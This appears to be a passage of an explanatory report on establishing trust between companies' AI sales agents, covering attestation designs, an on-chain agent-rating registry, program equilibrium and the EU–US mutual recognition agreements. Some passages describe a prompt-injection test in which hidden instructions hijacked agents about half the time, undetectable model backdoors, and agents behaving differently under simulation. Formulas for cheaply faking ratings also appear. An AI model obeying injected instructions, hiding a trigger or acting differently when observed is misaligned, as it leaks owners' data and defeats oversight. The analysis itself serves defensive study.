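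The manufacturer would also have to trust the certifier and the runtime. Anyone who obtained the certifier's private key could certify any program as harmless. This may still be better than trusting the supplier alone, since a certifier with many clients has a reputation to protect, but the manufacturer needs some reason to choose that certifier.

| Design | What the supplier's agent would present | Status in 2026 |
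|---|---|---|
| A2A (Linux Foundation) | A self-written card, with an optional signature | In production use |
| ATI (Nguyen and Husain) | A certificate and, in the released package, a report of its model, tools and instructions | Simulation and open-source package |
| Policy claims (Microsoft) | A signed statement of the supplier's rules | Proposed in April |
| Certified purity (McCann) | A certificate that its planning code cannot act directly | Company prototype with four components |
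| InterSAGE (Zou and colleagues) | Credentials for its skills and tools from their issuers | Concept paper, with proofs and performance tests still to come |
| Cross-domain framework (King and colleagues) | A short-lived credential and proof that it holds the key | Draft from March, with an expiry date in September |

A2A has by far the most users of these designs, but its evidence is the easiest to fake. This is partly because its designers set out to get agents communicating and left decisions about trust to the companies that use it.

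### Ratings in an open registry

A manufacturer that finds its supplier in a public directory may have no contract with it and no certifier in common. It could read earlier customers' reports, as shoppers do on a marketplace. ERC-8004, a protocol that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, offers this kind of feedback to agents whose operators have never met. It has one registry for agents' identities and another for feedback. A third would hold independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by mid-May.

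In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (June 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration (173,473) and every piece of feedback (about 155,000 records) on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the files that these entries pointed to and examined related payments.

To find fake reviewers, they traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged those whose money came from the same original source. One person can open thousands of accounts, but each one has to get its first money from somewhere.

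| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
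| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A common source of money does not prove collusion, since unrelated people may buy their first coins from the same exchange. But Xiong and colleagues also found that the largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving each the same scores and labels, which looks automated. The feedback also lacks supporting evidence, regardless of where the reviewers got their money. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment agents there use to buy services.

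The scores themselves are hard to interpret. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the label "review" scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 5 could be top marks or a disaster. The protocol's built-in summary takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target score t, an attacker needs one rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

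Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack but not a slower one, in which the attacker submits perfect scores until the average reaches the target. If an agent has n ratings that average m, raising the average to t takes n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four perfect scores to reach 90, and on Base these would cost about one cent. For the median agent on each blockchain, one perfect score was enough.

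The protocol's specification warns against relying on the unfiltered average. Outside services are supposed to select trustworthy reviewers and calculate better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that such services had not yet emerged at scale. The registries were also only a few months old and handled little money. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70. Ratings on a platform with real contracts and verified purchases could be far more reliable.

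In May 2026, though, the registry could not supply the breach rate the manufacturer needs. Establishing a rate of 0.018% takes about 16,700 clean orders, but an attacker could fabricate that many favourable reviews for about $45 at the median price on Base.

### When the right software misbehaves

Better hardware could expose a supplier that lies about its configuration. Some processors can measure the software they run and sign the result with a key that the computer's owner cannot extract. Nguyen and Husain suggest adding this to ATI but have not built it. It would work best for software on the supplier's own machines. If the supplier rents its language model from another company, the supplier's server can prove only which model it requested, and the other company would have to attest to which model ran.

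Even if all of this works and the manufacturer knows exactly which model, tools and instructions the sales agent is using, it still does not know how the agent will behave. In their tests of ATI, Nguyen and Husain hid an instruction in notes that an agent had to read, telling it to output text chosen by the attacker. The agent had a genuine identity and the approved configuration. The attacks failed 51% of the time without any of ATI's checks and 52% of the time with all of them. The outcome depended on the model, with two models never resisting and another resisting 93% of the time.

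For the sales agent, the hidden instruction might be a request in a subcontractor's email to attach the latest drawing. Every fingerprint would still match, even if the agent sent the drawing outside the company.

An agent's behaviour can vary under a fixed configuration even without an attacker. In Anthropic's replays of a hacking incident, a reminder about scope worked much less often when a few steps of the model's own activity followed it. A fingerprint of the model and its original instructions would have been the same in both cases.

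Attestation is still useful alongside tests. If the manufacturer has run thousands of trial orders with one version of the agent, a matching fingerprint is a reason to think the trials still apply. If the fingerprint changes, the manufacturer knows to test again before relying on the agent.

Proof of what software is running is also much more useful when the constraint is written in ordinary code. Suppose the supplier screens outgoing files with a short filter that checks each recipient against a list of approved ones. The manufacturer, or an auditor it trusts, can read the filter and work out what it does with any recipient. Proof that this exact filter is running, and that every outgoing file has to pass through it, then comes close to proof that the sales agent cannot send a drawing to anyone else. If the ban is only a line in the model's instructions, the same proof shows only that the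 model received that line.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied an ideal version of this situation, in which each side can read all of the other's software before deciding what to do. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier each hold some of the other's secrets and can either keep them or sell them to a rival. The table gives the supplier's profit first and the manufacturer's second, in thousands of euros.

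| | Manufacturer keeps | Manufacturer leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Supplier leaks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the manufacturer does, the supplier earns more by leaking: 4 instead of 3 if the manufacturer doesn't leak, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same holds for the manufacturer. If they deal only once and no court can punish a leak, both leak and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if neither leaked.

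Moshe Tennenholtz showed a way out in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player hands the decision to a program, and each program receives the text of the other as input. Both companies could submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to this one, keep the secrets. Otherwise, leak them.*

When both companies submit this program, the texts match and each company earns 3. If the supplier submits any other program, the texts differ and the manufacturer's program leaks, so the supplier earns at most 1. Neither company can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in a game played only once, programs like these can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents.

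Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space would make two honest companies leak each other's secrets. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by using simulation. With a small probability, say 5%, the program keeps the other company's secrets without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. Two such programs cooperate even if different people wrote them in different styles. The simulations eventually end, because each round has a 5% chance of being the last, which makes the average chain 20 rounds long.

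For this to work with real agents, the program that a company shows must be the one that makes the decision, which good attestation could establish. The reader must also be able to work out what the program will do, which is very hard with a neural network even when all its weights are open to inspection.

Tennenholtz's program has only one rule, so anyone who reads it knows what it will do with any input. A language model is made up of billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and none of them corresponds to a rule about drawings. The manufacturer could run a copy of the model to see how it answers one message, but a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ messages of just 100 fragments. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking them all, because the network's input is limited, but there are far too many to check in practice.

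A dishonest supplier could also hide the dangerous case on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a secret trigger that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the network. The paper's strongest result does not cover today's language models, but it undermines the idea that inspecting a model's weights is enough to rule out a backdoor. Tools that read a model's internal states, like those Anthropic used in its audits, can provide evidence about what it is doing, but not a proof that covers every input.

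Simulation has practical problems as well. To predict the sales agent's behaviour, the manufacturer would need the agent's instructions and data, including the lowest price the supplier will accept. No supplier would hand these over during a negotiation. The agent might also recognise the simulation and behave differently in it.

Tennenholtz's idea fits the small programs around the model much better. Two companies could agree on one short file gateway whose code both have read, and each gateway could release a drawing only to another that proves it is running the same code. The gateway could then refuse to forward drawings to anyone else, whatever instructions the language model sent. It could no longer control a drawing that had reached the workshop, where the machinist has to open it to cut the part.

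## How do countries recognise each other's rules and product tests?

The Dutch manufacturer can learn little from attestation and signed logs about what happens to a drawing once it reaches the supplier's workshop. Similarly, customs officials can open a crate and test the machine inside, but they can't see how carefully the foreign authorities supervised the factory that made it. Governments instead rely on each other in two ways, and they call both "mutual recognition". A country can accept another country's rules as good enough, or it can keep its own rules and accept only the other country's tests of whether a product meets them.

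Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20% alcohol, shows the difference between accepting another country's tests and accepting its rules. In the 1970s Germany let shops sell fruit liqueurs only if they contained at least 25% alcohol. If Germany had accepted only French laboratory tests, the authorities would have believed a Dijon laboratory that measured a bottle at 18%, but still kept the bottle off the shelves. If Germany had accepted French rules, shops could have sold the bottle because it was legal in France.

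The manufacturer has the same two options. It could accept a Californian auditor's finding that the supplier's agent follows the manufacturer's own confidentiality rule, and then it would not have to inspect the agent. Or it could accept the supplier's rule, including the supplier's view of what counts as confidential.

Countries seldom agree to accept each other's rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, found only two examples for goods: the European Union and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

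### The Cassis de Dijon judgment

The EU's version began with the liqueur. Rewe, a German retail group, asked the authority that ran Germany's spirits monopoly about importing it. In September 1976 the authority replied that Rewe could import the liqueur without a permit but could not sell it in Germany, because it was too weak. Rewe went to court, and the case reached the European Court of Justice, which interprets the treaties of what is now the EU. Those treaties ban import quotas between member states and any measure with an equivalent effect.

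In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that a minimum alcohol content had an effect equivalent to a limit on the quantity of imports when a country applied it to drinks lawfully made and sold in another member state. A country could still block a product to meet "mandatory requirements", which included tax supervision, public health, fair trading and consumer protection. Germany's minimum did not qualify, because a label would have protected consumers with less harm to trade, as Nicolaidis and Shaffer explain in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005).

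*Mutual Recognition* (Pelkmans, 2012) describes how the Court handles such exceptions. A government that wants to keep a product out has to show that its rule does not discriminate against foreign goods, rests on a proper assessment of the risk, is necessary, and restricts trade no more than it must. Even then, it has to admit the product if the Court finds that the home country's rules already protect people equally well, however much the technical details differ.

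Governments sometimes win these cases. The Netherlands restricted nisin, a preservative used in cheese, and the Court ruled in its favour because the scientists who testified disagreed about nisin's hazards.

When two countries want different levels of protection, the EU has to agree a common one. Since the 1980s it has often done this with short laws that set only the safety objectives and leave the technical details to voluntary European standards. One such law covers more than 40,000 types of machine.

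The judgment did not open the borders by itself, because inspectors routinely kept checking products against their own national laws. A later EU regulation therefore put the burden of proof on governments. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, a government that wants to block a product must now show the risk, hear the company and decide within 20 days, and the product stays on the market in the meantime.

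New national rules could also have undone the principle. Member states have to send drafts of new product rules to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and objections can suspend a draft for 3 to 18 months. Courts will not enforce a rule that a government failed to send in. Pelkmans reports that governments submitted close to 600 drafts a year between 1999 and 2005. Roughly half, about 2,100 in total, drew comments suggesting that they would create new barriers. Recognition would have eroded quickly without somebody reading every new rule, even among countries that had accepted the principle for two decades.

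### Australia and New Zealand

The Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, in force since 1998, uses a simplified version of the Cassis principle. Anyone who can legally sell a product in New Zealand can sell it in Australia, and vice versa. This includes products imported into either country from a third country.

The European Court compares two countries' objectives when a dispute arises, whereas Australia and New Zealand assume that their objectives match and list the exceptions in advance. By 2016 the permanent exceptions included agricultural chemicals, high-risk foods, medicines, road vehicles and gas appliances. Each country also keeps its own laws on how shops sell, store and transport goods, as long as those laws treat local and imported goods alike.

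A government that considers a product dangerous can temporarily exempt it from mutual recognition. Ministers from all the governments then decide whether to set a common standard, and a two-thirds majority binds them all. But governments often banned consumer products without starting this process, so the bans were unenforceable. Australia eventually moved to national bans.

Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, concluded that the arrangement was generally working well. But it warned that regulators did not always apply the arrangement, that oversight was weak and that the number of permanently excluded goods was growing.

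### Why there are only two examples

Both arrangements depend on institutions that few countries would accept. In the EU, the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding, and member states can outvote one another on common rules. Companies also have a right to sell in every member state, which goes further than being free of tariffs and quotas.

Australia and New Zealand enforce their recognition arrangement through laws passed by all the governments involved. They have no joint court, and the arrangement isn't a treaty, because the Australian states are parties to it and cannot sign treaties. New Zealand took part in the council in which Australia's federal and state governments coordinated their policies. The two countries also use common rules where they consider recognition too risky, and they share a food safety agency.

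Other close neighbours were also rich, friendly and alike in many ways, but did not accept each other's product rules to any significant extent. Correia de Brito and colleagues give the examples of the United States and Canada, and of the small European countries that traded freely with each other outside the EU. The researchers suggest that Australia was different because it was already in the middle of deep economic reforms. Its states had agreed to recognise each other's rules to raise productivity, and New Zealand joined on similar terms.

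Two successes are too few to show which of these conditions is essential. But the study also examined 99 regional trade agreements and found that, outside the two cases, none promoted mutual recognition of rules. Trust and a large volume of trade do not seem to be enough on their own.

### Accepting each other's tests

Far more countries accept each other's product tests than accept each other's rules. They usually do so through a mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Despite its name, an MRA covers only conformity assessment (testing, inspecting or certifying that a product meets stated requirements) and leaves both sides' rules unchanged.

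Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell radio equipment in the EU under a typical agreement of this kind. The Japanese government designates a laboratory in Japan, and the EU has to be satisfied that the laboratory is competent and knows the EU's rules. The laboratory tests the equipment against those rules and issues a certificate. The EU must accept the certificate as if a European laboratory had issued it, so the equipment can go on sale without a second test. European laboratories do the same for exports to Japan.

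Correia de Brito and colleagues describe the duties that usually come with such recognition. Each side tells the other about new rules at least 60 days before they take effect, except in emergencies, and reports changes to its list of testing bodies. Both keep checking products already on sale. If those checks raise doubts about a laboratory, either side can challenge its competence and have it suspended. A government that refuses a certificate must explain why in writing. A joint committee handles disagreements by consensus, and none of the separate agreements in the study's sample had a more formal process.

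A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) removes the second test, but a manufacturer may still need a separate production line for each market. The laboratory has to learn two sets of rules, and Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that it will pass the cost on to its customers. Most of the cost of technical trade barriers comes from differences between countries' rules, which these agreements don't change.

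The EU has therefore come to prefer what it calls "enhanced" agreements, in which the two sides align their rules or find them equivalent before accepting each other's tests. Its agreement with Switzerland has about twenty product chapters, most of which rest on Swiss laws that match the EU's. An agreement with the United States on ships' equipment uses International Maritime Organization rules, which both sides already followed.

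| Arrangement | Whose rules the product must meet | Who tests it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of rules | The home country's | Bodies in the home country | Australia and New Zealand |
| Traditional MRA | The host country's | Designated bodies in the home country | EU and Japan |
| Enhanced MRA | Rules that both sides have aligned or found equivalent | Designated bodies in the home country | EU and Switzerland |

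"Aligning" usually means that the smaller side adopts the larger side's rules. Nicolaidis and Shaffer note that the EU can set the terms because it has a large market and a working system already in place. A small supplier that wants a big manufacturer's business may likewise have to adopt the manufacturer's confidentiality rule.

### How well do the agreements work?

Governments had notified 139 mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) to the World Trade Organization by the time of the OECD study. The study identified 33 MRAs that were not part of a wider trade agreement. Most cover telecoms equipment, electronics or the manufacture of medicines. Telecoms and electronic products have to work together across borders, and their parts may cross several borders before assembly, so testing delays are especially expensive.

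The number of agreements is a poor guide to how many work. Correia de Brito and colleagues warn that little is known about how they function in practice, because governments rarely report on their use. Researchers have generally found that mutual recognition agreements (MRAs) increase trade, but the evidence is not very strong. They don't know how often companies use the agreements, or how much testing costs with and without one. The study looked most closely at the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, where only three of the six product chapters ever worked.

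An Asia-Pacific scheme for electrical goods, which governments can join in stages, also had more members signed up than relying on each other's tests. Seventeen of the 21 members of the regional forum had agreed to exchange information about their requirements, but only five accepted each other's test reports and only four accepted certificates.

### Managed recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute this reluctance to a loss of authority. When a host country recognises another's rules, it gives the home country authority over sales on the host's territory. German officials, for example, no longer decide how strong a liqueur in a German shop must be. Under a traditional MRA, the host gives up less because it still writes the rules, but it no longer controls who applies them.

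No government does this unconditionally. Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the result "managed" mutual recognition, and they identify four things that the two sides can adjust:

- **Prior conditions.** The two sides decide what has to be equivalent before recognition starts. For architects, this could be the content of their training, the way each country approves its schools, or the way it grants licences.
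- **Automaticity.** An architect with a foreign licence might be able to start work immediately, or might first have to make up for gaps in training.
- **Scope.** Recognition can cover some activities or customers and leave out others. A foreign insurer might be free to sell to large companies but not to households.
- **Guarantees afterwards.** The host can ask for joint monitoring, a way to settle disputes, safeguards for individual cases and a right to withdraw.

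Governments can trade these off. Two countries that don't yet trust each other's systems can begin with a narrow scope, monitor closely and extend recognition as they learn more. The manufacturer could likewise send the supplier drawings of simple brackets for a year before it sends anything valuable.

These conditions are meant to replace trust with what Nicolaidis and Shaffer call confidence. Trust, in their sense, exists between particular people, such as two inspectors who have worked together. Confidence depends less on individuals because it comes from regular contact between institutions and up-to-date knowledge of how the other side works. It also costs money, because somebody has to visit laboratories and read notices of changed rules, sometimes in a foreign language.

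Refusing to recognise any foreign rules or tests also strains regulators. The number of import shipments that the US Food and Drug Administration had to oversee rose from 500,000 in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, far more than its staff could examine. A regulator in this position relies on foreign authorities whether or not it has an agreement with them. Before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, for instance, the United States relied on other countries to oversee the packing of shipping containers and rigorously inspected only about 2% of those that arrived. After the attacks, it began posting its own customs officers at foreign ports.

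A company that lets its agents deal with any counterparty is in much the same position as the United States was before 2001. It relies on other companies' rules without having chosen which ones, and it has no right to be told when they change.

### The race to the bottom

Critics worry that recognition rewards weak rules. If a product that is legal in one country is legal everywhere, companies can base themselves where the rules are cheapest to follow. Other governments may then loosen their own rules to keep companies from leaving.

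Home governments may also care less about harm that happens abroad. Suppose a safety check costs a manufacturer €2 per product and prevents an average of €5 of harm to buyers. If all the buyers live in the manufacturer's country, the country gains €3 per product by requiring the check. If 70% of the products go abroad, its own buyers avoid only €1.50 of harm for every €2 spent. A government that counts only its own citizens' interests would then drop the check, even though buyers and manufacturers in all countries together would lose €3 per product.

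Nicolaidis and Shaffer answer that a chain of accountability can protect foreign buyers. Citizens hold their own regulators to account through elections, courts and public pressure. The regulators also answer to their foreign counterparts: they must announce changes to them, give reasons for decisions and justify themselves in a review. A regulator that lets standards slip risks its reputation with the others. Openness also lets citizens of the home country see what their regulator is doing and press it to protect them, which protects foreigners who buy the same products.

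Correia de Brito and colleagues write that a race to the bottom is seldom observed in practice. They cite the political scientist David Vogel, who found that European and American food and environmental standards had tended to rise rather than fall. But Vogel studied trade in general, and the United States and the EU do not recognise each other's rules in the way that EU members do. There is also contrary evidence from inside the EU, where some governments favoured domestic testing bodies by designating bodies that lacked the necessary competence or experience, until a reform in 2008 set clearer criteria.

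The chain is strongest when people in the exporting country use the same product as the foreign buyers. French drinkers, for example, would complain about a dangerous liqueur long before a German inspector noticed it. The chain is much weaker for goods that a country makes only for export. Nicolaidis and Shaffer also concede that safeguards are hard to enforce for services such as satellite television and internet businesses, which the host country cannot easily stop at the border.

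If a supplier leaks a manufacturer's drawing, the leak harms the manufacturer but may not harm anyone at the supplier. The manufacturer is better protected if the supplier keeps its own designs and all its customers' drawings under the same confidentiality rule. The supplier's engineers and other customers would then have their own reasons to object if the supplier weakened the rule.

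## Why did most of the 1998 EU–US recognition agreement fail?

In the 1990s the United States and the EU looked like good candidates for accepting each other's product tests. They were the world's two largest economies, and chief executives of their biggest companies lobbied for a deal under the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". Some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. The two sides signed an agreement in May 1998. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only two of its six product chapters were in operation, covering about a fifth of the expected trade.

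### What the two sides signed

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* consists of a framework and six annexes, one for each group of products. It is a traditional mutual recognition agreement (MRA), and under Article 4 it does not "entail mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations".

The annexes allowed for transition periods, in which each side was to learn how the other's testing bodies worked. Each side had one vote on a Joint Committee, whose decisions had to be unanimous. Either side could keep a testing body off the list by producing documented evidence against it, and regulators could still ban any product they considered unsafe. The agreement therefore depended heavily on regulators' willingness to make it work.

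| Annex | Transition period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational craft | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medicine manufacturing inspections | 3 years | Not in operation until the two sides renegotiated it in 2017 |
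| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Defunct in 2003 |

### Telecoms, interference and boats

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device neither disturbs other devices with its electrical signals nor malfunctions because of theirs. A laboratory can measure this, as it can many properties of a telephone or a radio. Telecoms makers were also moving towards international standards, so EU and US requirements were growing more alike. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing bodies for telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

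Even these annexes soon became less useful. In 1998 the EU let manufacturers declare for themselves that their telecoms equipment complied with its rules, and in 2004 it did the same for electromagnetic compatibility. American exporters no longer needed an approved laboratory for those declarations. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that MRAs are easiest to run for lightly regulated products, where cheaper alternatives often exist.

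The annex on recreational craft failed for a different reason. The EU required an outside body to certify boats, while the US Coast Guard let builders certify their own. The annex would have let American bodies issue the European certificates. But American exporters already worked with European certifiers who knew their boats, and saw little reason to switch. In 2006 the annex stopped operating after the EU added noise and exhaust limits to its boat rules. The annex covered only safety, so its certificates no longer met all the EU's requirements.

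### OSHA and the European laboratories

The electrical safety annex offered much more to European exporters than to American ones. The EU already let manufacturers declare their own electrical products safe. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, required a test by a laboratory it had approved. The annex gave European laboratories a way to get that approval.

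A European authority would assess a laboratory under OSHA's procedures and send the results to OSHA, which would then accept the laboratory or object to it. The annex required OSHA to rely on the European authorities for visits to the laboratories but left the final decision on the American side to OSHA. It didn't specify what would happen if OSHA doubted that a European authority had done its job properly.

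OSHA soon had such doubts. European authorities forwarded applications from 15 countries without significant review, and most were not in English. OSHA rejected several because they were incomplete or not in English, insisted on visiting laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began charging for the work. The European Commission considered this a breach of the agreement. Correia de Brito and colleagues fault both sides, arguing that the laboratories could easily have applied in English and that a joint committee whose members wanted to cooperate could have sorted out the missing paperwork.

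The negotiators had also tied the successful annexes to the electrical safety annex. Those on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility were to start only after a representative number of testing bodies had been accepted under it. This condition fitted the European approach. Egan (2000) reports in *Mutual Recognition and Standard-Setting* that the Europeans wanted one package in which gains and losses balanced, while the Americans preferred to settle each sector separately.

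The link meant that the dispute over electrical safety could hold up everything else. The US trade office's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the committee's second decision changed the transition terms for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility. Both annexes then started without electrical safety. Of the 30 decisions listed, 26 add or remove testing bodies, all for telecoms or electromagnetic compatibility.

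### Training assessors of medical devices

In the EU, private assessors inspect the makers of many medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did this itself. Under the 1998 agreement, European assessors would inspect European factories against the FDA's rules. They would also review some low- and medium-risk devices before sale, but the FDA would make the final decision.

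The two sides designed a confidence-building programme to find out which assessors could do this work. FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) sets out the procedure for European assessors:

1. A national authority proposes an assessor, with evidence that it knows American law and the FDA's guidance.
2. The assessor's staff attend seminars and training.
3. A manufacturer agrees to a joint inspection and hires the assessor.
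4. The FDA and the assessor inspect the factory together, if possible with the national authority watching.

Assessors could then carry out inspections alone. In the last six months of the transition, the two sides were to decide jointly which assessors had submitted enough good reports.

This plan was still a draft in June 2000, about halfway through the three-year transition. The FDA objected to several of the Commission's latest edits. It wanted to restore a deleted definition, invite consumer representatives to meetings, and soften a promise to give 12 weeks' notice of training. None of these disagreements looks fundamental, but they took up time the two sides needed for inspections.

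When the three years ended in December 2001, neither side was ready to list any assessors, so the Joint Committee added two years. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002) reports that over the next year the FDA carried out six joint audits with European assessors, one assessor made two inspections alone, and the FDA confirmed that two assessors met its criteria. The annex could start only with a substantial number of assessors on each side, and it was defunct by the end of 2003.

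The programme depended on manufacturers who were willing to hire an extra assessor for an inspection the FDA would attend anyway. It also had no budget of its own, and the FDA acknowledged in *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998) that it would have to cover the start-up costs from existing funds. When a member of the public warned that inadequate resources would endanger the whole effort, the FDA agreed and promised to do what its resources permitted.

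### Fifteen inspectorates for medicines

The medicines annex covered factory inspections, in which regulators check that a factory follows "good manufacturing practice", such as keeping equipment clean and records reliable. Under the annex, the FDA would normally accept a European inspector's report on a European factory, and European regulators would likewise accept the FDA's reports.

The EU and the US could not agree on what good manufacturing practice meant. Egan reports that this dispute brought the talks to a stalemate in 1996. The final annex gives both an American and a European definition, with a note that the two sides had agreed to revisit them. It makes acceptance of reports depend on whether the two regulatory systems are equivalent.

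The EU had to assess only one American agency, while the FDA had to assess inspectorates in 15 countries. The FDA wanted to examine each country's laws, organisation and practice as well as the EU's common rules, and it required national officials to take part in joint training and inspections. The criteria included inspectors' qualifications, safeguards against conflicts of interest, and the power to remove bad medicines from sale. The FDA had insisted on confidence-building measures partly because it also worried about the regulators of countries that might join the EU later.

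Uneven standards may have worried the Commission too. According to press reports from 2002, American experts suspected that it was ambivalent about the annex because the assessments might expose inconsistencies between member states. The two sides never finished the confidence-building work, and the annex never started, though neither side formally cancelled it.

### Incentives, law or different systems?

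Regulators' incentives explain much of the failure. If a dangerous medicine came from a factory that the FDA had not inspected, the public would blame the FDA, while exporters would get much of the savings from fewer inspections. Trade officials had pushed for the agreement, but regulators had to carry it out. One FDA official said the agency would not compromise its mission "for balance of trade purposes". The FDA also obtained a written understanding that it would cast the American vote on anything within its authority.

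But the FDA also had reasons to want the agreement. It had more foreign factories than it could easily inspect, and reliable European reports would have freed its staff to visit riskier places. Egan attributes its eventual consent largely to pressure from Congress, which was considering reforms of the agency. The FDA could expect to benefit from a working annex only after years of paying for assessments out of its ordinary budget.

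The agencies' legal duties may also explain the failure. The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations for certain electrical products. OSHA (2010) refused because it found that such a system would not give workers the high degree of protection its founding law required, though it said it was not calling the European system inadequate for Europe. However, this decision concerned manufacturers' declarations, whereas the 1998 annex concerned independent laboratories, which would have tested to American requirements and had the same status as American laboratories. OSHA's legal duties may therefore explain its caution, but they don't show that it had to keep European laboratories out.

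Differences between the two systems made every assessment more work, but they did not make recognition impossible. Canada evaluated the same 15 European medicine inspectorates in less time than the United States had allowed itself. Canadian officials may have applied a less demanding test, so the comparison doesn't prove that the FDA could have done the same.

The most convincing explanation is that the assessments were expensive because the two sides' systems differed, and the agencies that had to pay for them would gain little at first and be blamed for mistakes.

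### The medicines annex after 2017

The later history of the medicines annex supports this view. In 2012 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to rely on drug inspections by foreign authorities that it found capable of meeting American requirements. From 2014 FDA staff observed the EU's existing audit programme, in which inspectors from some member states audit the inspectorate of another. This gave the FDA evidence about many countries without a separate programme for each.

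The two sides agreed a new version of the annex in early 2017. The EU assessed the FDA, and the FDA assessed the member states' inspectorates one at a time. Recognition began in November 2017 with eight countries. The FDA added others as it completed their assessments, and by July 2019 it had recognised inspectorates in all 28 countries then in the EU.

The 1998 text already allowed the two sides to assess countries separately, listing some national authorities and leaving out others. In 2017, however, the FDA had clearer legal authority and an easier way to get evidence. It also had a stronger reason to finish the work, because more of America's medicines were coming from factories in countries such as India and China, and it wanted to send more inspectors there. European regulation had probably improved too, so no single change accounts for the success.

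The new annex mainly covers routine inspections of factories that make medicines for people. In 2023 the two sides extended it to veterinary medicines, initially for member states whose inspectorates the FDA had assessed for that purpose. The annex excludes human blood, tissues and organs, and the 2017 text deferred a decision on vaccines and plasma-derived medicines. Each side can still inspect a factory itself.

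### The 2025 statement on car standards

In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States said that for cars they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" (quoted in ETSC's *Mutual recognition deal with U.S. will cost lives on Europe’s roads*, 2025). Taken literally, this meant accepting each other's rules, which the 1998 agreement had expressly ruled out.

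The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, objected that the rules differ too much. Its communications director told Euronews (2025) that automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping systems and pedestrian protection tests are mandatory in the EU but not in the United States. An American test report therefore can't show that a car meets these EU requirements.

The Commission had earlier described a smaller plan. According to ETSC's *EU–US trade agreement moves forward as safety groups urge vigilance*, it wrote in May that standards were not up for negotiation, though the two sides might accept some of each other's test results where their safety and emissions requirements were identical. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) reports that after the joint statement, the Commission again expected the talks to focus on testing and certification.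 Any change to the EU's car standards would need new legislation.

The statement was not binding, and the plan for cars seems to have made little progress. In June 2026 the EU adopted two regulations to carry out its side of the trade deal, but EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) describes both as implementing tariff commitments. In October 2025 a group of cities and campaigners had asked the two sides, in a letter published by ETSC (2025), to develop common rules instead through the existing system of global technical regulations, in which the United States had shown interest for automated vehicles. That would take longer, but both sides' tests would then measure the same thing.

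### Applying the lessons to the manufacturer and its supplier

The annexes that worked covered requirements that a laboratory could measure, and the two sides largely agreed on what to measure. The Dutch manufacturer's €50,000 order limit and log format are similar, because someone can test whether the supplier's agent stops at the limit and whether it writes complete log entries. The ban on passing on drawings is more like good manufacturing practice, so the two companies should agree on what it means before they pay anyone to audit it.

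The companies should also start relying on the easy constraints before the hard one is ready. If the order limit is ready in March, the supplier's agent can start taking orders for standard parts that need no confidential drawings. The supplier might prefer to bring all the constraints into effect together, to give the manufacturer a reason to hurry its review of the confidentiality rules. But the electrical safety annex shows that the team doing the difficult review may not respond to that pressure, and the companies would lose trade in the meantime.

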